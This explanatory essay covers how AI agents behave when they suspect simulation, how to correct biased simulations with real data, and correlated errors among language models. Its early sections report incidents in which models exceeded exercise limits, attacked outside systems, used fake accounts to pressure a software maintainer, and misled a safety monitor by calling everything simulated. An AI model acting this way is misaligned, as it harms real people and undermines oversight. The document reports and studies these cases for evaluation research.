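Evaluators often worry about agents that behave better when they suspect a test, because the test makes them look safe. If an agent behaves worse when it suspects a test, the test exaggerates the danger only if the agent rarely mistakes reality for a simulation. If it made that mistake in 80 percent of real runs, its rate of harmful actions in real use would also be 32.4 percent.

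### Real systems that models called simulated

Mistakes of this kind happened in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined four cases from security exercises. In each, a model had to find hidden data in a practice network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and it gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to outside organisations.

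Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the configuration error and to the models' belief that everything was simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on the models' own statements. Its researchers then took transcripts of the incidents up to a point shortly before a harmful action, changed one detail and let the model continue. This method is useful because everything before the change comes from a real event.

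Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In replays, the researchers added signs that the system was real just as the model was about to commit to a harmful plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the system was or might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent, the same as without the added signs. Bluntly stating that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, though in 22 percent of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

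Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company. When asked, it usually said that it had permission to be there. The researchers varied the evidence on both points:

| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the outside system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Proof that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system refusing access | 23% |
| An explicit prohibition from the operator | 0% |

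Permission affected this model's behaviour much more than realism did. A test that varied only how real the setting looked would have found no effect and missed the role of permission.

These results also make b hard to measure. Mythos 5's statements were a poor guide to what it did, so counting how often a model writes that it is in a simulation may be unreliable. The statements also depended on how the researchers asked. When they described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, the model admitted possible real harm 27 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the system's responses one at a time judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems, but in the original run the model clearly said this in only 1 percent of its steps. The questioning could explain part of this gap, since the researchers asked the copies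 directly and nobody had asked the model during the run.

A model's statements that its setting is simulated can also mislead an automated monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent.

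One weakness of replays is that the record already contains many questionable steps when the replay begins, and a model may continue just because it has been going that way. Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. The original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction that works in a short test may have little effect late in a long task.

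A single real run can be misleading too, because it is ground truth about what happened but very little evidence of how often it would happen. One of the four models, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it identified the system as real. In replays from the same point, it stopped only about 5 percent of the time, so the original run was less reassuring than it looked.

### The incidents rebuilt as simulations

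Anthropic built a fully simulated version of the security exercise to estimate how often its models take severely harmful actions. The exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. With 150 runs, the margin of error is at most 8 points, so Mythos 5 clearly behaved worse in this setting.

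The figures are poor estimates of what would happen in real use, because the AI model that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often real work presents a similar situation. In every run with severe harm, the tested model had also written, correctly in this case, that something in its surroundings was fake.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a separate incident at AISI in July 2026. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, as it usually did in security tests at the time. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reports no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people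 or organisations in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 percent, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

This figure and the 82 percent in Anthropic's simulation both indicate that Mythos 5 has the tendency, but the difference between them does not measure the sim-to-real gap. The exercises were different, the two teams counted different kinds of action, and nobody was trying to provoke the model in AISI's test.

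AISI also built simulated copies of its own test, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used them to study the causes of the model's behaviour. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

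Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. Anthropic is more cautious about how far its simulated results apply to the real world. The two positions are compatible if they concern different questions. Mythos 5 did similar things to real targets, so evaluators have little reason to dismiss its behaviour in a setting just because it called that setting simulated. However, its remark does give them good reason to doubt that the behaviour is equally common in reality.

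#### Whether newer models are better or more suspicious

AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training, or the newer models might have behaved well because they recognised the test.

Anthropic's simulated exercise gives some evidence of better training. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to do severe harm. In the notation above, both b and f fell. But this evidence relies on what the models wrote about their surroundings, the measure that worked badly for Mythos 5. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

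The improvement also depended on the situation. Anthropic gave newer models the records of the real incidents and let them choose the next step. Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay of the Mythos 5 record but in almost no replays of the internal research model's record. Newer models also do not always behave better. AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

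### Making tests harder to recognise

Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal behaviour this serious. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Anthropic has since added one, and is adapting its tests to include impossible tasks, runs of thousands of steps and several agents working together. Other tests imitate an ordinary workplace. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) places models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory.

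Simulated people are one of the hardest parts to get right. In Anthropic's exercises, a language model writes their messages, and Anthropic notes that the messages can read that way. The study by Zhou and colleagues suggests that such messages might be easy to spot. With its usual instructions, GPT-5-mini used a long dash in 59 percent of its messages as a customer, compared with 1.7 percent for people. This matters little when a test measures whether an agent can process a refund, but it could matter a great deal when the test measures whether the agent deceives someone, because the agent may infer from the dashes that there is no real person to deceive. For such tests, a simulated user has to seem human as well as lead to the right result.

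More realistic simulations could also make models more likely to mistake a real system for a simulated one. Many of the environments in which developers train models are simulated, and Anthropic suspects that this biases models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 settings a model has encountered were simulated. A clue that is 100 times as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one still leaves odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of a simulation. More convincing simulations would make such clues less informative, so the odds would favour a simulation even more strongly.

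Training can instead address what the model does once it suspects a simulation. Anthropic objects to a model inferring that harmful actions are acceptable in a simulation, even if it is in one, because it may be unable to tell. If f equals r, the formula gives the same rate in the test and in real use, whatever b is. Evaluators can check whether f equals r by telling the agent in half of the runs that everything is simulated, and in the other half that everything is real. The statement has to be explicit, as it was in the replay that stopped Mythos 5, because subtler signs that the setting was real changed what the model wrote without changing what it did.

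## Correcting a simulation with a small sample of real outcomes

A biased simulation can still be useful to someone who knows how large its bias is. Zhou and colleagues suggested using results from people to correct agents' scores with simulated customers, and statisticians have developed methods for doing this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods with a more common practice in studies that use language models in place of people to answer surveys or take part in experiments.

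The common practice is *heuristic validation*, in which researchers show that simulated people responded like real ones in earlier studies, then use only simulated people in a new study. In *statistical calibration*, researchers also collect some real responses in the new study, measure the simulation's error on them, and correct the result for that error. Unlike calibration as defined earlier, this adjusts the final estimate, not the simulation's parameters.

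### What past resemblance cannot rule out

Hullman and colleagues argue that heuristic validation can never rule out systematic bias. They draw on an econometric analysis by Ludwig and colleagues to give two conditions under which simulated responses could safely replace real ones.

One condition is that the model's training data contain none of the scenarios being tested. Otherwise the model may be repeating published results, and matching them is poor evidence that it can predict the results of a new study. Few researchers check this. In a review of 53 studies comparing language models with people, only one used new scenarios.

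The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to compare. Suppose supporters of two parties both donate 50 dollars on average, and a model predicts 52 dollars for one party and 48 for the other. Each prediction is within 4 percent of the truth, and the average error is zero. But a researcher who compares the parties will find a 4-dollar difference that doesn't exist. In a test by Egami and colleagues, a language model's labels were 90 percent accurate, but the 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

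To check this condition, a researcher needs real responses in the new study. Anyone who has enough of them no longer needs the substitute.

Running the simulation more often doesn't correct its bias. Suppose 45 percent of real people would answer yes to a question, but 50 percent of simulated people do. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, calculate that a standard 95 percent confidence interval based on 100 simulated answers would contain the true figure 81 percent of the time. With 1,000 answers, it would do so only 11 percent of the time, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

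The argument rules out a guarantee, but many users don't need one. Someone who only wants to know whether support for a policy is closer to 20 or 80 percent can tolerate an error of ten points. For that purpose, a good record on a random sample of similar questions would be evidence that the simulation is adequate. But questions with known answers are rarely a random sample. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a system that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result.

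Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, experiments with simulated respondents but doesn't use them in its reporting. It notes that simulated answers tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. According to Hou and Wang, when Pew's researchers simulated three recent questionnaires, the share of people choosing each answer was off by about 12 percentage points on average across nearly 300 questions.

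Simulated people can also help researchers choose which experiments to run with real ones. In a comparison by Ashokkumar and colleagues that Hou and Wang review, GPT-4's predictions of experimental effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects but a slope of 0.56, so when GPT-4 predicted that one effect would be 10 points larger than another, the real difference was about 5.6 points on average. The predictions were more reliable for ranking effects than for estimating their size. Hullman and colleagues still expect many false leads when simulations are used to choose experiments, because most effects in behavioural science are small and a slight bias can look like one. In the largest comparison they discuss, language models produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

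### Measuring the error on matched cases

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method of statistical calibration. It gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the system that makes the predictions, which can be a simulation.

The method needs n *matched cases*, for which the researcher has both a real outcome y and a simulated outcome f. It also needs a much larger number, N, of cases with only a simulated outcome. Let ȳ and f̄ be the averages over the matched cases, and F̄ the average over the other simulated cases. The estimate of the real average is

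F̄ + (ȳ − f̄).

The part in brackets measures the simulation's error and cancels it on average. If the true average is 0.6 and the simulation's long-run average is 0.7, then F̄ and f̄ will both average 0.7 and ȳ will average 0.6. The estimate will average 0.7 + (0.6 − 0.7) = 0.6. A bias of any size cancels in the same way.

This calculation assumes that the matched cases and the other simulated cases are random samples from the same population. The real outcomes must also be held-out data, or the measured error will tend to be too small.

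The variance of the estimate is

σ_f²/N + Var(y − f)/n,

where σ_f² is the variance of the simulated outcomes. The first term comes from the limited number of simulated runs and is usually tiny. The second is the uncertainty in the correction. It depends on how much the simulation's error varies from case to case, not on how large the error is. If a simulation overestimated every outcome by exactly the same amount, a single matched case would be enough to correct it. In general,

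Var(y − f) = σ_y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_yσ_f,

where σ_y² is the variance of the real outcomes and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes across the matched cases.

### What 100 real cases are worth

Suppose a developer tests an agent with 10,000 simulated customers, and it succeeds with 70 percent of them. The developer also recruits 100 real customers and simulates the same people making the same requests. The agent succeeds with 62 of the real customers and 72 of their simulated counterparts. The estimate is

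0.70 + (0.62 − 0.72) = 0.60.

This is slightly below the 62 percent observed with real customers. The 100 matched cases were a little easier than average in the simulation (72 percent versus 70 percent), so they were probably a little easier in reality too.

The estimate's precision depends on the correlation. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so σ_y² is 0.2356 and σ_f² is 0.2016 in the matched cases. With a correlation of 0.7,

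Var(y − f) = 0.2356 + 0.2016 − 0.3051 = 0.1321.

Dividing by 100 and adding 0.000021 for the simulated runs gives a variance of 0.001342. A plain average of m real cases has a variance of 0.2356/m, so combining the 100 real cases with the simulation is as precise as averaging about 176 real cases alone. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance rises to 0.003085, which is only as precise as averaging about 76 real cases, so the developer would get a more precise answer by ignoring the simulation and averaging the 100 real cases.

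The loss occurs because subtracting f̄ also brings in its random variation. Most of this variation cancels when real and simulated outcomes rise and fall together, but otherwise it adds to the noise.

Giving the simulation a weight, λ, between 0 and 1 prevents the loss. The estimate becomes

ȳ + λ(F̄ − f̄).

At λ = 0 this is the plain average of the real cases, and at λ = 1 it is the original estimator. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the weighted estimator is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the real data alone. Hou and Wang derive the best λ, which can be written as ρ(σ_y/σ_f)/(1 + n/N). The table applies this weight to the developer's 100 customers.

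| Correlation | Matched cases with different outcomes | Worth at full weight | Best weight | Worth at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 14 | 176 | 0.75 | 194 |
| 0.3 | about 32 | 76 | 0.32 | 110 |
| 0 | about 45 | 54 | 0 | 100 |

In practice, the developer has to estimate the best weight from the same 100 cases. This adds some uncertainty, so a useless simulation could still make the final estimate slightly worse.

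More simulated runs would hardly improve these figures. Even with unlimited runs, n real cases give at most the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) real cases used alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes in individual cases. Doubling the effective sample size requires a correlation of 0.71, and multiplying it by ten requires 0.95. The higher correlations reported for world models are between policies' average scores, so they don't show how many real trials a world model could save.

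### Simulated survey respondents

For surveys, the gains have been small so far. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used three questions from American surveys with known results. The first asked what people had eaten in the past day, to estimate their energy intake. The second asked them to compare their standard of living with their parents', and the third asked them to rate how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The team simulated the respondents with four language models and four methods (two kinds of instructions and two kinds of extra training), then corrected the results with 100 real answers. The table gives the range across the four methods, averaged over the three questions.

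| | Error, as a share of the true average | Change in the worth of 100 real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 35–86% | – |
| Corrected, full weight | 7–19% | −32 to −43% |
| Corrected, best weight | 3–5% | +1 to +7% |

Most of the fall in error from the first row to the last comes from the 100 real answers. The best weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates were close to plain averages of the real answers. The last column shows what the simulation added. The largest gain for any one question was 14 percent, for energy intake, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35.

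A much larger study by Broska and colleagues, which Hullman and colleagues describe, gave a similar result. It combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data gave estimates at most as precise as those from 11,275 human decisions alone.

Better models may increase these gains, but people's inconsistency sets a limit. Hou and Wang report a study by Park and colleagues in which simulations based on long interviews and survey answers correctly predicted 72.8 percent of a person's answers to other questions, compared with 60.4 percent for simulations that had only demographic facts. When the same people answered the questions again, they gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time.

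Researchers can use some of their real answers to train the model and the rest to correct it, but they can't use the same answers for both. Krsteski and colleagues tried several ways of dividing 1,000 real answers about food. The error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction. Training on more answers made the estimates more precise but more biased.

#### Correcting an average leaves other errors in place

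The correction applies to only one quantity. In an example from Hou and Wang, two groups of equal size answer yes 30 and 70 percent of the time, but a simulation gives 50 percent for both. The overall average is 50 percent in both the real and simulated data, so there is nothing to correct, even though the simulation misses the 40-point difference between the groups.

Correcting the overall average can make the result for one group worse. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated answers about food to match the corrected average, the error fell for six of the seven groups they examined. For men it fell from 13.9 to 8.7 percent, but for women it rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. A shift that is right for the whole population can be too large for a group whose simulated answers were already nearly right. Reliable figures for women require enough real answers from women to correct their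 average separately.

### Real and simulated robot trials

The method has saved more effort in robotics. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* describes SureSim, which combines real trials with a physics simulator. The team tested how well a robot arm picked up and placed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single image and ran the same policy on it in simulation. Each attempt scored between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. Each analysis used 60 matched pairs of real and simulated scores, plus simulated scores for 700 or about 2,100 other objects.

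One of the two policies had learned to pick up only a tomato. The other was π₀, a general-purpose policy that the team had trained further on seven objects.

| | Tomato policy | π₀, four starting positions | π₀, three easier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Average simulated score, matched cases | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
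| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

In the last column, the simulator's average was only 5 points too low, about as close as for the tomato policy, but using the simulator saved nothing. The robot succeeded almost every time, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The difference between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did, so adding the simulation at full weight made the estimate less precise.

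For the tomato policy, the variances alone suggest that 60 real scores combined with the simulation could be as informative as up to about 115 real scores alone. A 25 percent reduction in the real scores needed makes those 60 equivalent to only 80. One reason for the gap is that SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for samples of any size, a stronger guarantee that makes them wider.

The team also raised the correlation without more real trials by using the same random seed for the policy in both settings and averaging simulated attempts from 20 starting points close to the real one. A single simulated attempt may fail by chance, and averaging removes much of that noise. However, repeating a case improves the prediction only for that case and doesn't increase N, which requires new objects or new people.

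One weakness of the experiment is that the extra simulated objects came from public libraries of 3D models, not from the same collection as the real ones. The team removed library objects that had no counterpart among the real ones, but the two sets may still differ. For π₀ with four starting positions, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on the matched objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The estimator therefore lowers the real average by the same amount, from 0.825 to 0.777. This correction is right if the matched objects were easier than those the policy will handle in use, but not if the library objects are just harder than real ones.

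### When the real sample is the wrong one

A correction can make an estimate worse if the real cases come from the wrong population. Suppose a simulation overestimates an agent's success rate by 10 percentage points with paid volunteers but by only 2 with ordinary customers. If the simulated rate is 0.70, a correction based on volunteers lowers it to 0.60, which is further from the true customer rate of 0.68 than the uncorrected figure was.

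Statisticians can reweight volunteers to match the population in age, education and other recorded traits. This works if volunteers and other people with the same traits would give the same answers on average, which the volunteers' data cannot confirm. Hou and Wang suggest stating how much the simulation's error might differ between the volunteers and the population. If the difference is at most 5 points, selection can bias the corrected average by at most 5 points.

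A correction also applies only to the conditions under which the real outcomes were collected. If the developer replaces the agent, changes the language model that plays the customers, or asks a different question, the simulation's error may change. Training a policy for longer in the simulation can also change the error, as in the example of the careless grasp.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, try to apply what researchers learn from old questions to new ones. They start with many questions that real people have already answered. For each question, they calculate a confidence interval from a few simulated answers and check whether it contains the real average. They then add simulated answers, which narrows the intervals, until too many intervals miss the real average. They use the largest number of simulated answers that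 keeps misses acceptably rare to estimate how many real people the model is equivalent to.

On 385 opinion questions, answers from GPT-4o, the best of eight models, were about as informative as answers from 58 real people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, each model was only as informative as about 20 people or fewer. A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of up to 13 points, so a user who generates 10,000 answers and reports a margin of 1 point greatly overstates the precision.

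This method needs no real answers to the new question, but it assumes that the new question resembles the old ones. Its guarantee also holds only on average across questions. As Hou and Wang point out, intervals could be right 99 percent of the time for nine-tenths of the questions and 59 percent for the rest, and still be right 95 percent of the time overall. A researcher with an unusual question may be relying on the worse intervals without knowing it.

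### When there are no real outcomes

With no real outcomes, n is zero and the correction cannot be calculated. A different method would not help, because the information is missing. Hou and Wang note that two populations can have identical profiles but answer a survey differently. A simulation that receives only the profiles will produce the same output for both, so it cannot show which population is the real one.

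Most brain models lack ground truth for the quantities that matter most, such as the activity of every neuron in a whole brain or the effects of rewiring one class of neuron.

A few real measurements exist for some parts of a brain model, such as a small share of the connection types in the 2015 Blue Brain model. Modellers could calculate the model's average error on measured connection types and use it to correct the others, provided they had not used the same measurements to build the model. But laboratories didn't choose which connection types to measure at random. They tend to study cells they can find and record from easily, so the model's error may be different for the other types.

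If the real outcomes are firing rates recorded by electrodes, the correction would carry over the electrodes' unknown bias. Suppose a model's neurons fire 0.3 times a second on average, and the electrodes record an average of 1. The correction would add 0.7 to the model's rate, even if the true rate were 0.3.

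## When several simulations agree with one another

When there are no real outcomes to check a simulation against, people often compare it with other simulations. If models with different assumptions give the same result, that result is called *robust*, and it probably doesn't depend on a mistake in any one of them.

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, gave this argument its best-known form: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every workable model of a population contains false simplifications, and a biologist can't always tell whether a result comes from them or from the biology. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications, and relying on the results they agree on.

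His example of a robust result is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. One model had a few distinct habitats and another had a continuous range of them. Both ignored genetics, so he added a third model with a simple genetic system. All three supported the result.

His counterexample is the claim that species with a high growth rate have smaller populations on average. It can be derived from a standard equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r its growth rate and K the number the environment can support. But adding a term −px, for animals killed by outside predators, can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the population from 500 to 750. Levins concluded that biologists could not state the claim as fact.

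### What agreement among false models can prove

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if at least one of them is true. Modellers usually know that all their models are false, and false models can agree on a falsehood. Orzack and Sober also thought Levins was trying to confirm a claim about nature without looking at any data.

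Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, answered with a classic pair of equations for prey (V) and predators (P):

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators per prey caught. On average, there are m/(ab) prey and r/a predators. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators. This is called the Volterra principle.

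A second model also limits the prey to K, the number that the environment can support. This limit removes the first model's endless cycles, but the Volterra principle still holds. The table uses a = 0.01, b = 0.1 and K = 2,000, with a pesticide that lowers r from 1 to 0.8 and raises m from 0.5 to 0.7.

| | Prey before | Prey after | Predators before | Predators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 500 | 700 | 100 | 80 |
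| Model with limited prey | 500 | 700 | 75 | 52 |

Weisberg then asks what shared structure in the models produces the result. In both, the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. The robust theorem is therefore that a general pesticide will help the prey if a real system has this structure and nothing else interferes. Weisberg thinks such theorems are likely to be true, but a farmer still needs evidence that a particular field meets these conditions. For example, if a shortage of nest sites kept the predators at 50 with or without the pesticide, the second model's prey equation would give 1,000 prey before spraying and 750 after.

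The two models' agreement shows that the result does not depend on letting the prey multiply without limit, but it does not test the assumptions the models share. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* makes the general point that a robust result can be false because every model in the family contains the same false component.

Data can test those shared assumptions. Lehtinen (2016), in *Allocating Confirmation with Derivational Robustness*, accepts that agreement adds no direct evidence for a result, but argues that a model's other results may support that result indirectly. If the predator models also predicted how fast prey recover after a cold winter, and field counts matched, that would be some evidence for the structure behind the Volterra principle. Levins likewise replied that modellers use observations both to choose the common core and to test its predictions.

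*Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010) argues that such replies miss the point of the objection, which is whether the models are independent.

### Counting independent simulators

Independence can be given a number. Suppose k simulators make errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of c. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)c)/k.

For independent simulators c is 0, and the variance is σ²/k. The average of k correlated simulators is therefore only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

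effective number = k/(1 + (k − 1)c).

The table applies the formula to 31 simulators, the number of simulated users that Zhou and colleagues compared. The correlations are assumptions, not measurements from their study.

| Correlation (c) | Effective number of 31 simulators | Limit for any number of simulators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | none |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

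At a correlation of 0.5, 31 simulators count as about two, and a thousand more would add almost nothing.

A large effective number of simulators doesn't protect against an error they all share. If 31 simulated users each overrate an agent by 10 points, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, their average will have a standard error of only 0.9 points but will be about 10 points too high. The effective number will still be 31, because it depends on the correlation between errors, and adding the same amount to every error doesn't change that correlation.

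The formula applies to averages, and unanimous answers to a yes-or-no question work differently. If each simulator is right 80 percent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, a "yes" from one of them has a strength of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Three independent simulators that all answer yes have a combined strength of 4³, or 64. If all the simulators instead give one shared answer in half of the cases and answer independently in the rest, c is 0.5, and the strength of three agreeing falls to 0.656/0.104, or about 6. With 31 simulators it falls to about 4, the same as for a single one. Thirty-one independent simulators would almost never be unanimous, even when the true answer is yes, so when all 31 agree, they are nearly always sharing an answer.

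### Family trees of climate models

Climate scientists have dealt with this problem for longer than most, because they can't check a forecast for 2100 and have dozens of models to compare. Research centres borrow one another's code, and as late as 2010 the field had no systematic way to assess how independent its models were.

In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (2023), Kuma, Bender and Jönsson used published descriptions to trace the code ancestry of 167 climate models and found 12 main families. Masson and Knutti compared outputs instead in *Climate Model Genealogy* (2011), grouping models by how similar their patterns of temperature and rainfall were. Models from the same institution, or with versions of the same atmospheric component, tended to produce similar patterns.

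Similar outputs are an imperfect sign that two climate models are related, since two accurate models would also produce similar outputs. Comparing the models' errors partly avoids this problem. *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2011) compared errors in simulations of the twentieth-century climate and estimated that 24 models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones.

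Scientists use these measurements to weight the models. In a scheme that Knutti and colleagues published in 2017, a model loses weight if it matches observations poorly or closely resembles other models. Leaving accuracy aside, the weight is

1/(1 + the sum of its similarities to the other models),

where similarity runs from 0 for unrelated models to 1 for identical ones. If two identical models predict 4 degrees of warming and an unrelated one predicts 2, the plain average is 3.3 degrees. The scheme gives each copy a weight of one half, which brings the average down to 3.

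Weighting stops a large family of models from counting for more than a small one, but it can't remove an error that all the families share. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker asked whether agreement among current models on an interesting hypothesis about the future climate shows that the hypothesis is likely to be true, justifies much more confidence in it, or makes the existing evidence for it more secure. None of the arguments she considered supported any of these conclusions. The models' predictions also rest on physics and past observations, so this isn't a reason to dismiss them. The philosopher Dethier attributes the problem to agreement itself, and expects other ways of using the same models to be more informative.

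### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models are related in similar ways. Many are trained on overlapping collections of text, and some are built from the same base model. Researchers can measure their shared errors directly by giving them thousands of questions with known answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same option on questions they both got wrong.

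| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared the same basic design. A model that reads images and the text-only model it was based on gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. But two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99 percent of the time. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and design. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore not give a varied panel.

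Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than from how the models were built. A question may have a tempting wrong option that people would also choose, or the answer key may be wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions that 100 people had answered, so the models' errors can be compared with human errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct.

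On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. Nine independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Across three sets of questions, the models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. People also shared mistakes, but less than the models did, and groups of ten human answers were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

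Kohli's figures also show how much a unanimous panel is worth:

| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models agreed | 290 | 29 |
| At least one disagreed | 430 | 251 |

The panel was unanimous on 40 percent of the questions it got right and 10 percent of those it got wrong. Unanimity was therefore about four times as likely when the panel was right, and it raised the chance of a correct answer from 72 to 91 percent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) warns, based on a small set of science questions, that agreement between GPT and Claude models is not itself evidence of correctness. Kohli's results suggest the milder conclusion that agreement is evidence, but far weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be.

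Voting can be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

#### Mixing families helps less than expected

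Kohli found that the three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied why mixing families helps so little. They tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

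p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. If both models accept a fifth of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint mistakes from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving both error rates reduces them to 4.2 percent.

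Correlations between pairs are also a poor guide to how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that estimates of group failure based on pairs were 2.5 to 8.3 times too low for open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science.

#### What this means for simulated users and video models

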